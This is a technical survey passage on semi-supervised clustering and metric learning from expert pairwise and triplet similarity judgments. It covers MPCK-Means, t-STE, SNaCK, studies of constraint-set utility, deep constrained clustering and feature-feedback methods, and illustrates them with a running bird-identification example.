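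If we delete the beak coordinate, A and C are both at 0 and B is at 2. With a weight $w$ on colour, the distance from A to C is $\sqrt{w \times 0^2} = 0$ whatever $w$ is, so no weight can satisfy the condition in Xing and colleagues' objective that this distance be at least 1. COP-KMeans could put A and C in different groups to satisfy the cannot-link constraint, but it would have no basis for deciding which group the next photograph of the same colour belongs in.

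### Combining constraints with a learned distance

Bilenko and colleagues combined the two approaches in an algorithm called MPCK-Means. In its simpler version, with one distance for all clusters, it minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( d_M(x_i,\mu_{l_i})^2 - \log\det M \Big) + \sum_{\substack{\text{must-link}\\ l_i \ne l_j}} w_{ij}\, d_M(x_i,x_j)^2 + \sum_{\substack{\text{cannot-link}\\ l_i = l_j}} \bar{w}_{ij}\,\big( d_{\max}^2 - d_M(x_i,x_j)^2 \big)$$

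Here $l_i$ is the cluster of item $i$, $\mu_{l_i}$ is that cluster's centre, and $w_{ij}$ and $\bar{w}_{ij}$ set the importance of each constraint. The first sum keeps items close to their centres, and its logarithm term stops $M$ from shrinking to zero. The other two sums are penalties for broken constraints, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two items. The penalty for breaking a must-link constraint is largest when the items are far apart, and for a cannot-link constraint when they are close, because the current distance is then badly wrong about the pair.

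The algorithm alternates between assigning items to clusters and updating the centres and $M$. Unlike COP-KMeans, it can break a constraint if satisfying the constraint would distort the clusters too much. It also learns from the unlabelled items, because the first sum covers all of them. Another version learns a separate $M$ for each cluster, so the clusters can have different shapes.

Bilenko and colleagues tested MPCK-Means on six datasets of 116 to 351 items. It produced better clusters than either constrained grouping or metric learning alone. Even a few constraints helped when used to choose the starting clusters. Metric learning sometimes lowered accuracy at first and raised it only with many more constraints, probably because weights learned from a few constraints are unreliable.

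On a dataset of wines, the constraints added little because the algorithm had already found good weights without expert input, by scaling each feature according to how much it varied.

The tests used up to 1,000 random constraints, although 351 answers would have labeled every item in the largest dataset. Random pairs are therefore an inefficient way for an expert to convey labels they already know.

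### Positions learned from triplets alone

Some methods don't use the model's features at all. They give every item a position in a new space, called an embedding, and move the items until their distances agree with the triplets. One such method is t-STE, short for t-distributed stochastic triplet embedding. In two dimensions, with its usual setting, it gives the triplet "$i$ is more like $j$ than like $k$" the probability

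$$p_{ijk} = \frac{(1+d_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{(1+d_{ij}^2)^{-1} + (1+d_{ik}^2)^{-1}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in the embedding. The algorithm searches for the positions that make the sum of $\log p_{ijk}$ over all of the triplets as large as possible. At the original positions of A, B and C, the triplet "A is more like B than like C" has a probability of 0.29. If the points move until their distances match the reweighted ones, the probability is 0.59.

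Tamuz and colleagues introduced a closely related method, crowd kernel learning, in 2011. Wilber and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in two dimensions for certain settings.

Because t-STE doesn't compute positions from features, it can place the sparrow far from the dunnock even when the feature that distinguishes them is missing, as long as the ornithologist's triplets separate them. But it can't place a new photograph until someone compares it with others. It may also need very many comparisons. For 10,000 items there are about 500 billion possible triplets, though many are redundant.

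### Mixing triplets with the model's features

Wilber and colleagues reduced the number of triplets needed by adding distances from a neural network. Their method, SNaCK, minimises

$$-\lambda \sum_{(i,j,k)} \log p_{ijk} \;+\; (1-\lambda) \sum_{i \ne j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

The first part is the t-STE objective. The second part penalises embeddings that separate the network's neighbours. $P_{ij}$ is large when items $i$ and $j$ are close in the network's representation, and $Q_{ij}$ is large when they are close in the embedding. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

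They tested SNaCK on 776 photographs of 14 species of woodpecker and vireo. The network had already learned to classify 186 other bird species. The researchers revealed the species of some photographs and converted these labels into triplets, each with two birds of one species and one of another. They then clustered the embedding and assigned each cluster its most common species. With 10 labels, the assigned species was correct for 58% of the photographs in the examples they show. This rose to 76% with 50 labels and 89% with 200. Random guessing would be correct for about 7%.

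SNaCK did better than MPCK-Means and label propagation, though both also did well. But when Wilber and colleagues replaced the network's bird features with features from a general-purpose network, SNaCK usually did worse than the other methods did with the bird features. With simple hand-designed image features, SNaCK was only slightly better than having the expert label photographs one at a time.

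In the same experiment, a classifier trained on 50 expert labels and SNaCK's guesses for the remaining training photographs reached 78.8% accuracy. Without the guesses, it needed 95 expert labels to do as well.

The bird triplets came from species labels, but a second experiment used human judgments of taste. Crowdworkers saw a photograph of a dish and a grid of 12 others, and chose the four they thought would taste most similar to it. This produced 958,400 triplets about 10,000 dishes. On triplets kept out of training, SNaCK was wrong 28% of the time and t-STE 33%, compared with 50% for random guessing. SNaCK also needed fewer triplets to reach a given error rate. Appearance was evidently a useful starting point, even though foods that look alike, such as guacamole and wasabi, can taste completely different.

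The network's features can also override the expert. SNaCK moved one photograph labelled as a red-headed woodpecker into a cluster of pileated woodpeckers because the bird looked so much like them. Wilber and colleagues think the label was probably wrong, and present this as a way to find mistakes. But a correct judgment would also look like a mistake if it depended on something the network represents poorly.

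Amid and colleagues start from features too, but they ask which of three items is least like the other two. The expert may answer "don't know", which the algorithm interprets as a sign that all three are about equally far apart. When she does pick an odd one out, the fitted distances have to satisfy

$$\delta(i,k) \ge \gamma^2\,\delta(i,j) \quad\text{and}\quad \delta(j,k) \ge \gamma^2\,\delta(i,j)$$

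where $k$ is the odd one out, $\delta$ is squared distance, and the experiments set $\gamma^2$ to 2. The algorithm looks for the table of similarities that satisfies these conditions while staying as close as possible to the one it computed from the features. A softer version allows some violations, which makes it less sensitive to inconsistent answers.

This method transforms the existing features, so it can calculate distances for new items without asking the expert again. For the same reason, it cannot separate the sparrow and the dunnock, which SNaCK could move apart.

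Amid and colleagues compared their method with others on handwritten digits and photographs of scenes. The table shows the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Method | Judgments used | Natural or man-made scenes | Even or odd digits | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering alone | None | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| ITML | Pairs | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
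| SKkm | Pairs | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| LSML | Comparisons | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Amid and colleagues, strict version | Comparisons | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Amid and colleagues, softer version | Comparisons | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The table does not show that comparisons are better than pairs. LSML, which Liu et al. (2012) introduced in *Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons*, also learned from comparisons but did worse than both pair-based methods. The pairs came from only five labelled items per class, while the comparisons could involve any item in the dataset. Amid and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods that use different kinds of judgment may not be entirely fair. All the judgments came from known labels, so the results don't show how consistently people would answer.

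More recent work uses similarity judgments to adjust large pretrained vision models, which a later section describes.

### Choosing which pairs and triplets to ask about

Wagstaff and Cardie observed that a constraint is redundant if the algorithm would have grouped the two items correctly anyway. Because random constraints still helped on three of their four datasets, they suggested that well-chosen ones could help more.

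An algorithm can choose pairs so that each answer implies as many others as possible. In Wagstaff and colleagues' tests, 100 random constraints settled about 48% of the pairs among 47 soybean plants. The algorithm could instead keep one representative of each known group and ask the expert whether the next plant belongs with each representative in turn. With four groups, at most 135 answers would settle all 1,081 pairs. This takes more answers than labelling the 47 plants, but the expert doesn't need to know the diseases' names.

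To find all the groups early, an algorithm can pick the item farthest from those it has already grouped. As in core-set selection, the algorithm uses the model's distances, so with the bird model it might take a long time to find a second kind of beak.

An algorithm can also query the pairs it is least certain about, but this has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. The model would group the sparrow and the dunnock together with high confidence, so the algorithm would not query that pair, even though a cannot-link constraint on it would reveal that a feature is missing.

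Crowd kernel learning chooses the triplet comparison with the highest expected information gain about an item's position. BALD uses the same measure to choose its queries.

Some comparisons are unnecessary because earlier answers imply them. If A and B are more alike than A and C, and A and C are more alike than B and D, then A and B must be more alike than B and D. McFee and Lanckriet remove these comparisons before training.

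Asking about many items at once can be faster, but the resulting triplets are not independent. Each screen in the food experiment gave 32 triplets, because each of the four chosen dishes counts as closer than each of the eight others. But there are only 495 ways to choose four dishes from 12, so one screen can provide at most 9 bits of information, whereas 32 independent yes-or-no answers could provide 32. In another demonstration, Wilber and colleagues sorted emoji by emotion by drawing boxes around groups of them, and collected 20,000 triplets in a few minutes. The number of triplets is therefore a poor measure of how much an expert has contributed.

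### Giving conflicting judgments separate dimensions

Judgments of similarity can all be right and still conflict, because they may be based on different features. An ornithologist may judge bird A to be more like B than C when she compares beaks, but more like C than B when she compares colour, and no single distance measure can satisfy both judgments.

McFee and Lanckriet represent comparisons as a graph, in which each comparison is an arrow from the more similar pair to the less similar one. If the arrows form a loop, no embedding can satisfy all the comparisons. Their algorithm adds the comparisons in random order and leaves out any that would complete a loop. This makes sense if the contradictions are mistakes, but in the ornithologist's case it would discard a correct judgment about either beaks or colour.

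In 2004 Memisevic and Hinton, in *Multiple Relational Embedding*, proposed a way to keep both. All of the items share one embedding, but each kind of similarity has its own weights on the dimensions. For A, B and C, the colour judgments could put all their weight on one dimension, where A and C coincide, while the beak judgments put theirs on another, where A and B coincide. Kinds of similarity that agree can share dimensions. The method minimises

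$$\sum_c \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i,j} P^c_{ij} \log \frac{P^c_{ij}}{Q^c_{ij}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad Q^c_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert R^c(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\lVert R^c(x_i-x_k)\rVert^2\right)}$$

For each kind of similarity $c$, which covers $N_c$ items, $P^c_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$. The corresponding similarity in the embedding is $Q^c_{ij}$, where item $i$ has position $x_i$ and $R^c$ contains the weights for kind $c$.

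Memisevic and Hinton tried this on 90 photographs of three toy cars, each seen from many angles. They gave the model the pixel distances between photographs and specified which photographs showed the same car. In the resulting three-dimensional embedding, one dimension separated the cars and the other two captured rotation. An embedding of the pixel distances alone mixed car identity with rotation.

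Another experiment used 698 computer-generated faces that varied in pose and lighting. For 100 of them, the model was given separate similarities for two directions of pose, for lighting and for overall brightness. It represented each of these four properties along its own dimension, and the other 598 faces were mostly in the right order along each one. The similarities came from known settings of the images, so the experiment didn't test human judgments. The results were presented as plots, without error rates.

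The algorithm needs each judgment labelled with the kind of similarity it refers to, so the ornithologist would need to specify whether she was comparing beaks or plumage. Wilber and colleagues cite a later method that learns several maps from a single set of triplets. The embedding of items without any judgments still depends on their original features. Memisevic and Hinton's method got the pose wrong for a few very dark faces, apparently because their pixels were too different from those of the labelled faces with the same pose.

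## When similarity constraints lower accuracy

Similarity constraints usually improved the clusters in the experiments described so far. Most of those results were averages over many random sets of constraints, but an ornithologist supplies only one set. *Measuring Constraint-Set Utility for Partitional Clustering Algorithms* (Davidson, Wagstaff and Basu, 2006) examined sets individually and found that many made the clusters worse, even though every constraint came from the true labels.

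### Correct constraints, worse clusters

Davidson and colleagues used four standard datasets of 150 to 351 items each: Glass, Ionosphere, Iris and Wine. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 sets of 25 random pairs of items. A pair became a must-link constraint if its two labels matched and a cannot-link constraint if they differed.

The experiments tested COP-KMeans, MPCK-Means and the two methods that MPCK-Means combines: PC-KMeans, which can break constraints at a penalty, and M-KMeans, which uses them only to learn a distance. Each algorithm ran with and without the constraints from the same initial cluster centres, so any change in accuracy came from the constraints.

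The table shows the share of constraint sets that lowered accuracy, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. Accuracy here is the Rand index, the share of all pairs of items that the algorithm correctly puts together or keeps apart.

| Dataset | COP-KMeans | PC-KMeans | M-KMeans | MPCK-Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 28% (+0.4) | 1% (+25.4) | 11% (+17.1) | 0% (+28.3) |
| Ionosphere | 26% (+0.1) | 77% (+0.1) | 0% (0.0) | 77% (0.0) |
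| Iris | 29% (+3.1) | 19% (+4.0) | 36% (+5.6) | 36% (+3.8) |
| Wine | 38% (+0.7) | 34% (+0.3) | 87% (−2.0) | 74% (−2.7) |

These shares include drops in accuracy of any size. On Ionosphere, 77% of the constraint sets lowered the accuracy of MPCK-Means, but its average accuracy hardly changed, so most of those drops were probably tiny. The Iris results are more worrying for someone with a single set of constraints, because more than a third of the sets lowered the accuracy of M-KMeans even though it gained 5.6 points on average.

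*When is Constrained Clustering Beneficial, and Why?*, a companion paper by Wagstaff, Basu and Davidson from the same year, shows how much accuracy depends on which constraints are used. COP-KMeans clustered the Iris dataset 100 times from the same starting point, with a different set of 50 constraints each time, and its accuracy ranged from 82.2% to 93.4%.

The two algorithms that learn a distance were already 93.3% accurate on Wine without constraints, so they had little room to improve, and 25 pairs could easily make good weights worse. *An Algebraic Approach to Constrained K-means Clustering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer tests. Constraints had little effect when ordinary k-means already did very well or when the data did not suit k-means, and the paper suggests that they help most between these two extremes.

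### One number with two names

Both 2006 papers try to explain the harm by first running the algorithm without constraints and counting how many constraints the result breaks. For an algorithm $A$ that produces the grouping $P_A$, and a set of constraints $C$, the score is

$$I_A(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}[P_A \text{ breaks } c]$$

If the ornithologist gives ten constraints and the unconstrained clusters break four, the score is 0.4. Davidson and colleagues call this score "informativeness" and treat a high value as good, because the constraints add something the algorithm could not work out alone. The companion paper uses the same measure, averaged over several unconstrained runs, but calls it "inconsistency" and treats a high value as bad, because the constraints conflict with the algorithm's assumptions.

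Each paper's results support its own interpretation. Davidson and colleagues generated 5,000 sets of three constraints and kept the sets whose constraints did not conflict. Among these, informative sets usually gave higher accuracy than uninformative ones. On Glass, for example, M-KMeans was 58.1% accurate with informative sets and 49.6% with uninformative ones. Wine was again an exception for both algorithms that learn a distance. Wagstaff and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 between inconsistency and accuracy across all four datasets and algorithms. For individual algorithms, the correlation ranged from −0.60 for PC-KMeans to −0.98 for M-KMeans.

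The two findings are compatible because the correlation is with final accuracy, not with the gain from adding constraints. When the constraints come from random pairs, the share that the unconstrained clusters break is an estimate of the share of all pairs they get wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[I_A(C)] = 1 - \text{Rand index of } P_A$$

M-KMeans had a Rand index of 93.3% on Wine without constraints, so the expected score is 0.067, and Davidson and colleagues measured 0.06. For COP-KMeans on Ionosphere, the expected and measured scores are both 0.41. The match is looser on Glass. A high score therefore mostly indicates that the algorithm did badly without constraints. Such an algorithm often still has low accuracy after receiving them, but it also has the most room to improve, as the large gains on Glass suggest.

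The score can also be equally high whether the constraints add useful information or create a conflict the algorithm can't resolve. In the previous section, photographs A, B and C had the colour and beak coordinates (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The ornithologist linked A to B and separated A from C. Ordinary k-means with two clusters would group A with C and leave B alone, which breaks both constraints and gives a score of 1. Giving the beak coordinate more weight fixes this. If we delete the beak coordinate, the score is still 1, but no reweighting can help because A and C are now identical.

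### Coherence and the equal-difference conflict

Davidson and colleagues' other measure, coherence, compares the constraints with each other. It treats each constraint as a line segment between its two items and compares every must-link segment with every cannot-link segment.

1. Project the must-link segment onto the line through the cannot-link segment, like a shadow.
2. Measure how much of the cannot-link segment the shadow covers.
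3. Repeat with the two segments swapped.
4. Count the pair of constraints as coherent if both overlaps are zero.

The coherence of the set is the share of pairs that pass:

$$\mathrm{COH}(C) = \frac{\#\{(m,c) : \text{both overlaps are zero}\}}{|C_{ML}|\,|C_{CL}|}$$

Here $C_{ML}$ and $C_{CL}$ are the sets of must-link and cannot-link constraints, and $m$ and $c$ are one constraint from each set. Perpendicular segments are coherent because an algorithm can shrink distances in one direction and stretch them in the other. Parallel segments that lie side by side are incoherent because the must-link constraint requires shrinking distances in the same direction that the cannot-link constraint requires stretching them. The companion paper adds a simpler measure, distance incoherence, which is the share of must-link and cannot-link pairs in which the must-link items are further apart than the cannot-link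 items.

The simplest conflict is easy to prove. Suppose that $x$ and $x'$ must link, $y$ and $y'$ cannot link, and the two pairs have the same difference vector, $x - x' = y - y' = v$. For every Mahalanobis matrix $M$,

$$d_M(x,x')^2 = v^{\top} M v = d_M(y,y')^2$$

The distance within each pair is the same under every $M$, so no choice of $M$ can bring the must-link pair closer together than the cannot-link pair. If the cannot-link difference is $t\,v$ instead, its length is $|t|$ times the must-link length under every $M$.

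Correct answers can produce this conflict. Suppose three equally brown birds are 10, 12 and 14 centimetres long. The two shorter birds have slender beaks and the longest has a stout one, so the ornithologist links the 10 and 12 centimetre birds and separates the 12 and 14 centimetre birds. Both pairs have the same difference vector in colour and length, (0, 2). Adding beak depth as a feature makes the vectors different, so a learned distance can treat the pairs differently.

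Ordinary k-means can satisfy both constraints without using beak depth, by putting the two shorter birds in a cluster centred at 11 centimetres and the longest in its own cluster. The conflict arises only when an algorithm treats "same group" as "close together".

Neither measure of coherence detects this conflict, because the two segments meet at 12 centimetres without overlapping and the must-link pair is no further apart than the cannot-link pair. A perfectly coherent set can therefore contain constraints that no Mahalanobis distance can separate.

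When Davidson and colleagues discarded the 500 least coherent of their 1,000 constraint sets, average accuracy usually rose a little. For M-KMeans on Wine, it rose from 91.3% to 93.3%, which only matched the result without constraints. For MPCK-Means on Iris, it fell slightly. Wine had the highest average coherence of the four datasets, although Davidson and colleagues attribute the harm constraints did there to incoherence.

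### Constraints that reinforce the wrong feature

Davidson and colleagues also tried to sort 271 photographs of faces by sex, using the brightness of each pixel as the features. They gave the algorithms two constraints in each of 100 trials. MPCK-Means was 51.9% accurate without constraints and between 49.9% and 66.3% accurate with them.

The most helpful constraints linked people of the same sex who faced in different directions, and separated a man from a woman who faced the same way. The harmful ones linked people who faced the same way and separated people who faced in different directions. Both kinds were correct about sex, but the harmful ones biased the algorithm toward grouping faces by direction.

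The harmful constraints that Davidson and colleagues show as examples had an informativeness of zero, meaning that the clusters found without constraints already satisfied them. A constraint that an algorithm satisfies for the wrong reason can therefore lower accuracy. An ornithologist could mislead a bird model in this way by linking two yellow birds with stout beaks and separating one of them from a brown bird with a slender beak. Both judgments are right, but the model could take them to be based on colour rather than beak shape.

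The best accuracy in this experiment is less impressive than it seems. Because 215 of the photographs show men, putting every photograph in one group would give a Rand index of 67.1%. The examples illustrate how constraints can lower an algorithm's accuracy, but none of the algorithms sorted the faces well.

### Whether the measures predict harm

Van Craenendonck and Blockeel, in *Limitations of Using Constraint Set Utility in Semi-Supervised Clustering*, tested the measures on seven clustering methods and six datasets. They used sets of 25 to 1,600 constraints between items in 70% of the data, and measured accuracy on the other 30%. Adding constraints lowered accuracy in 45% of the runs. Several methods also used the constraints to choose the number of clusters, so some of the loss of accuracy may have come from choosing the wrong number.

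Across all runs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.66 with consistency (one minus inconsistency) and 0.75 with coherence. Within individual datasets, the correlations nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.17 to 0.20 for consistency and from −0.19 to 0.04 for coherence. The measures can indicate which datasets are hard to cluster, but they are little help in deciding which constraints to trust within a single dataset.

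Wagstaff and colleagues suggested choosing the algorithm with the lowest inconsistency. Van Craenendonck and Blockeel tested this rule, scoring each result as a fraction of the best accuracy any method achieved on the same problem. The rule averaged 0.713, whereas always using one version of MPCK-Means averaged 0.814. On Iris the rule gave no basis for choosing, because all the methods produced identical clusters before they received constraints.

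*Discriminative Ordering Through Ensemble Consensus* (2025) uses the same quantity more safely, as part of a score for ranking finished clusterings. Adding constraints to the score rarely made the ranking agree less with the true labels, and the first few constraints brought most of the benefit. Because the clusterings are already finished, the constraints cannot distort the distances that produced them, though they can still favour a bad clustering.

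### Harm from the algorithm

Some of the harm comes from how algorithms use constraints. Boecking, Jeanselme and Dubrawski (2022), in *Constrained Clustering and Multiple Kernel Learning without Pairwise Constraint Relaxation*, object to translating group membership into distance. Two items in the same group may naturally lie at opposite ends of it, so pulling them together can distort a sensible distance measure.

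Their method clusters the data with each of many similarity measures, without imposing the constraints, and keeps the measure whose clusters satisfy the most constraints. In effect, it searches for the measure with the lowest inconsistency. On 146 datasets it ranked first 37.7% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the next best method, by Xing and colleagues.

A version limited to reweighting the original features also beat older metric-learning methods on many of the datasets. Those methods had often failed to find better available weights. Accuracy dropped somewhat when the constraints were less coherent, but the order of the best methods did not change systematically. These results rank methods against each other, so they don't show how often using constraints lowered accuracy compared with using none.

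Steger, Geiger and Śmieja (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Chain Aggregation*, found a more severe failure. Their algorithm moves items between clusters one at a time, or in blocks joined by must-links, and breaks a constraint only when it can't avoid it. On the Ionosphere dataset, with half as many constraints as items, the agreement between its clusters and the true classes fell almost to the level of random grouping.

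Steger and colleagues attribute this drop to the starting positions. The algorithm begins by putting the items in each cannot-link pair in different clusters, but it chooses arbitrarily which item goes where. Ionosphere has only two classes, so if a pair starts the wrong way round, each item blocks the other from moving to the correct cluster. With a third cluster, one of them could move out of the way.

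Removing the cannot-link constraints eliminated the initial drop in accuracy, but when there were many constraints, keeping the cannot-link ones generally gave better results. The expert's answers were correct and the algorithm could represent the right grouping, but it could not reach that grouping from its starting point.

### Learning the representation with the clusters

Davidson and Basu later returned to the problem with Zhang, Zhan in *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering* (2021). Their method starts with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. It then adjusts the network and the clusters together, so the constraints can change the representation.

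The network gives item $a$ a probability $q_{aj}$ of belonging to cluster $j$. The probability that items $a$ and $b$ belong together, and the losses for the two kinds of constraint, are

$$s_{ab} = \sum_j q_{aj}\,q_{bj} \qquad \ell_{ML} = -\log s_{ab} \qquad \ell_{CL} = -\log(1 - s_{ab})$$

If one bird has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two clusters and another has 0.2 and 0.8, $s_{ab}$ is 0.26. The loss is 1.35 for a must-link constraint and 0.30 for a cannot-link constraint. Training alternates between these losses and others that sharpen the clusters and keep the network able to reconstruct the items.

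This avoids the equal-difference conflict because a network can bend the feature space, moving the 10 and 12 centimetre birds together and the 14 centimetre bird away. It still cannot separate a sparrow and a dunnock with identical features, because it gives them identical probabilities. With two clusters, $s_{ab}$ is then at least 0.5, so the cannot-link loss is at least 0.69. Training on that constraint would push the predictions for both birds towards fifty-fifty.

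Zhang and colleagues tested 100 random sets of 3,600 constraints on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and news stories. They gave the older methods the autoencoder's features too. The table shows the share of sets that lowered accuracy.

| Dataset | Constrained spectral clustering | COP-KMeans | MPCK-Means | Deep clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19% | 45% | 11% | 0% |
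| Clothing | 23% | 27% | 37% | 6% |
| News stories | 28% | 73% | 80% | 0% |

They conclude that their method does not suffer from the negative effects of constraints. That conclusion is too strong, given the 6% on clothing, but the improvement is large. The spectral method is harder to compare because it used a smaller sample with 180 constraints. All the constraints came from class labels that a network can largely recover from the pixels or words, so the tests did not include an expert who relies on a feature missing from the network's input.

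With 600 constraints on the digits, accuracy was 90% with the clustering loss, which uses the unlabelled items, and 33% without it. Without that loss, the network fitted the few constraints and learned little about the other digits. Starting from the autoencoder's weights did not always help. On clothing, a network that started with random weights did slightly better.

Another experiment added errors by turning true must-links into cannot-links and vice versa. The error rates below are relative to the number of correct constraints.

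| Dataset | No errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.2% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Clothing | 73.7% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 68.1% | 58.7% |
| News stories | 95.0% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 75.2% |

At 20%, the constraints no longer improved accuracy on the digits and barely improved it on the news stories. Normalised mutual information, another measure of agreement with the true classes, was already lower on the digits at 10% than with no constraints, and at 20% it was lower on all three datasets. The network left most of the false must-links unsatisfied but satisfied most of the false cannot-links, often by moving an item to a cluster of similar-looking ones. One cluster contained threes, fives and eights.

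Steger and colleagues' algorithm was more sensitive to errors. When 30% of the items were labelled and a tenth of those labels were wrong, on four of seven datasets the results were worse than with no labels. Wrong labels do more damage than wrong constraints because each label generates constraints with every other labelled item. If 10% of labels are wrong, 19% of the pairs of labelled items include at least one wrong label.

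Both experiments used random errors. A missing feature produces correct answers that conflict in a consistent way, and a network might respond to those differently.

A language model can also supply the constraints. In *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints* (2026), such constraints produced better clusters than no constraints on every dataset. When they covered 40% of the texts, accuracy rose by more than two percentage points on two of the datasets. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the gains level off as constraints accumulate, even if all are correct.

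### When a network fails to learn from human judgments

A network that can learn a new representation may still not learn a good one. For *Can machine learning account for human visual object shape similarity judgments?* (2020), German and Jacobs collected 17,325 triplet judgments from 99 people. In each judgment, a participant chose which of two invented three-dimensional objects was closer in shape to a third, regardless of viewing angle. Each object had one of three possible parts at each of four locations.

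German and Jacobs first fitted Mahalanobis distances to three fixed representations. With pixels, the best distance predicted about 62% of the choices of the most attentive participants, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from a pretrained vision network did only slightly better. A list of each object's parts, which does not depend on the viewing angle, reached 78% to 79%.

They then showed that a small network could work out the parts almost perfectly from either the pixels or the pretrained features, provided its training included every part from every angle. So the information was there and the network could extract it. Finally, they trained networks on the human judgments alone, with the triplet loss

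$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \max\big(0,\; \lVert f(t)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(t)-f(n)\rVert^2 + m\big)$$

where $t$ is the target object, $p$ is the one the person chose as more similar, $n$ is the other, $f$ is the network's representation and $m$ is a required margin. These networks predicted the judgments worse than a Mahalanobis distance fitted to any of the fixed representations, including pixels. Some networks collapsed and gave every image the same position, which makes each term of the loss equal to $m$.

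German and Jacobs blame the optimisation rather than the network's capacity. If a network's next-to-last layer lists the parts and its last layer multiplies them by a matrix $B$, squared distances in its output are Mahalanobis distances with $M = B^{\top}B$, so a network can match the successful distance exactly. Fitting $M$ directly is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall, but training the network's weights is a non-convex problem. Like the network, one of the four metric-learning algorithms searched for a factor of $M$ instead of $M$ itself, and it did worse than the others on the list of parts.

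That is reasonable evidence, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. FaceNet, a face recognition network trained with the same kind of loss, succeeded even though its problem was probably non-convex too. It had millions of examples and a procedure for selecting useful triplets, while these networks had at most 17,325 judgments and no such procedure. German and Jacobs acknowledge both differences. If many of the objects people judged similar also faced the same way, the networks could have learned about viewing angle instead of shape, much as the harmful constraints on faces encouraged MPCK-Means to do.

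## Correcting a model with examples and explanations

German and Jacobs's networks may have learned to compare objects by viewing angle because a triplet records which object a person chose but not why. An expert can supply the missing reason by giving the model examples that contradict what it has learned, correcting it after it cites a past example as its justification, or saying which properties a label depends on.

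Sometimes an expert can spot a model's mistake only by seeing the reasons for its predictions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the hospital had given asthma patients better care from the start. More records from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as protective would know at once that something was wrong.

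### Counterexamples and edited examples

A yellow warbler with a slender beak is a counterexample for a model that has learned to label yellow birds as stout-beaked. Uncertainty sampling rarely finds such items, but an ornithologist who suspects this shortcut can search for them. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface for this kind of search, aimed at concepts for which the classifier has no feature. A later section covers theory on which examples teach best when teacher and learner differ.

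An expert can also make a counterexample by editing an item. *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which Kaushik and colleagues had people turn positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. The rest of each review stayed the same, so only the changed words could account for the new label. Models trained on a mixture of original and edited reviews generalised better.

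In Erskine and colleagues' own interface, the expert picks a point on a graph and draws an arrow in the direction that would change its label, so no new items are needed. An extra loss is close to 0 if the model's prediction changes as the arrow indicates, and close to 2 if it changes the other way. They demonstrate the interface on artificial groups in two dimensions, where the person and the model are given exactly the same features.

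Neither method works as intended when the model lacks a feature the expert uses. If the ornithologist edited a photograph to give a sparrow a dunnock's beak, the bird model would not detect the change, and an arrow on a graph of colour and length cannot represent a different beak.

Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, tested edits on students' questions to an automated course assistant, which sorts the questions into 26 types. The teacher labels a question, marks the words that matter and those that don't, and approves replacements for the important ones. The teacher approved "submit" and "give", among others, as replacements for "turn" in "How do I turn in an assignment?" The system used this feedback to generate an average of 16 variations per question.

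After about 200 questions, the error rate was 4.2% lower, in relative terms, than with active learning, and 14.9% lower than with questions labelled in random order. When the system used a dictionary and a language model to replace important words without the teacher's approval, the error rate was slightly higher than when it left those words alone. A dictionary lists synonyms for "turn" regardless of what the word means next to "in".

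This feedback took four to eight times as long per question as a plain label, and one teacher spent 72% of their time approving replacements. Even when compared by time spent, the system ended with the lowest error rate. But the teachers were two of the paper's authors, who knew how the system worked and how they would measure it.

### Explaining why two examples differ

In discriminative feature feedback, an algorithm justifies each prediction by citing an earlier item with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the right label and names a feature that the new item has and the cited one lacks. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues introduced the protocol in 2018. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives an example in which the feature "has gills" explains why a dolphin, unlike a halibut, is not a fish.

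Suppose a collection contains finches, warblers and herons, and the first photograph shows a finch. Sabato's algorithm starts with no rules, and whenever no rule applies, it predicts the label of the first photograph. Its first three mistakes could go like this.

| New bird | Prediction and cited example | Expert's correction | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | Finch, like the first photograph | Warbler, because the beak is slender | Every bird is a warbler |
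| Finch | Warbler, like the first warbler | Finch, because the beak is stout | A bird is a warbler unless its beak is stout |
| Heron | Warbler, like the first warbler | Heron, because the legs are long | A bird is a warbler unless its beak is stout or its legs are long |

The algorithm creates each rule without conditions and adds a condition whenever the rule causes a mistake. The next heron fits no rule, so the algorithm labels it a finch. After that mistake, the algorithm creates a rule for herons and adds conditions to it in the same way.

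The theory assumes that the items fall into $m$ groups, and that any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. If the expert always follows the protocol, the algorithm makes at most $m(m-1)$ mistakes, or six for these birds. This limit holds however many features the expert could name, even infinitely many.

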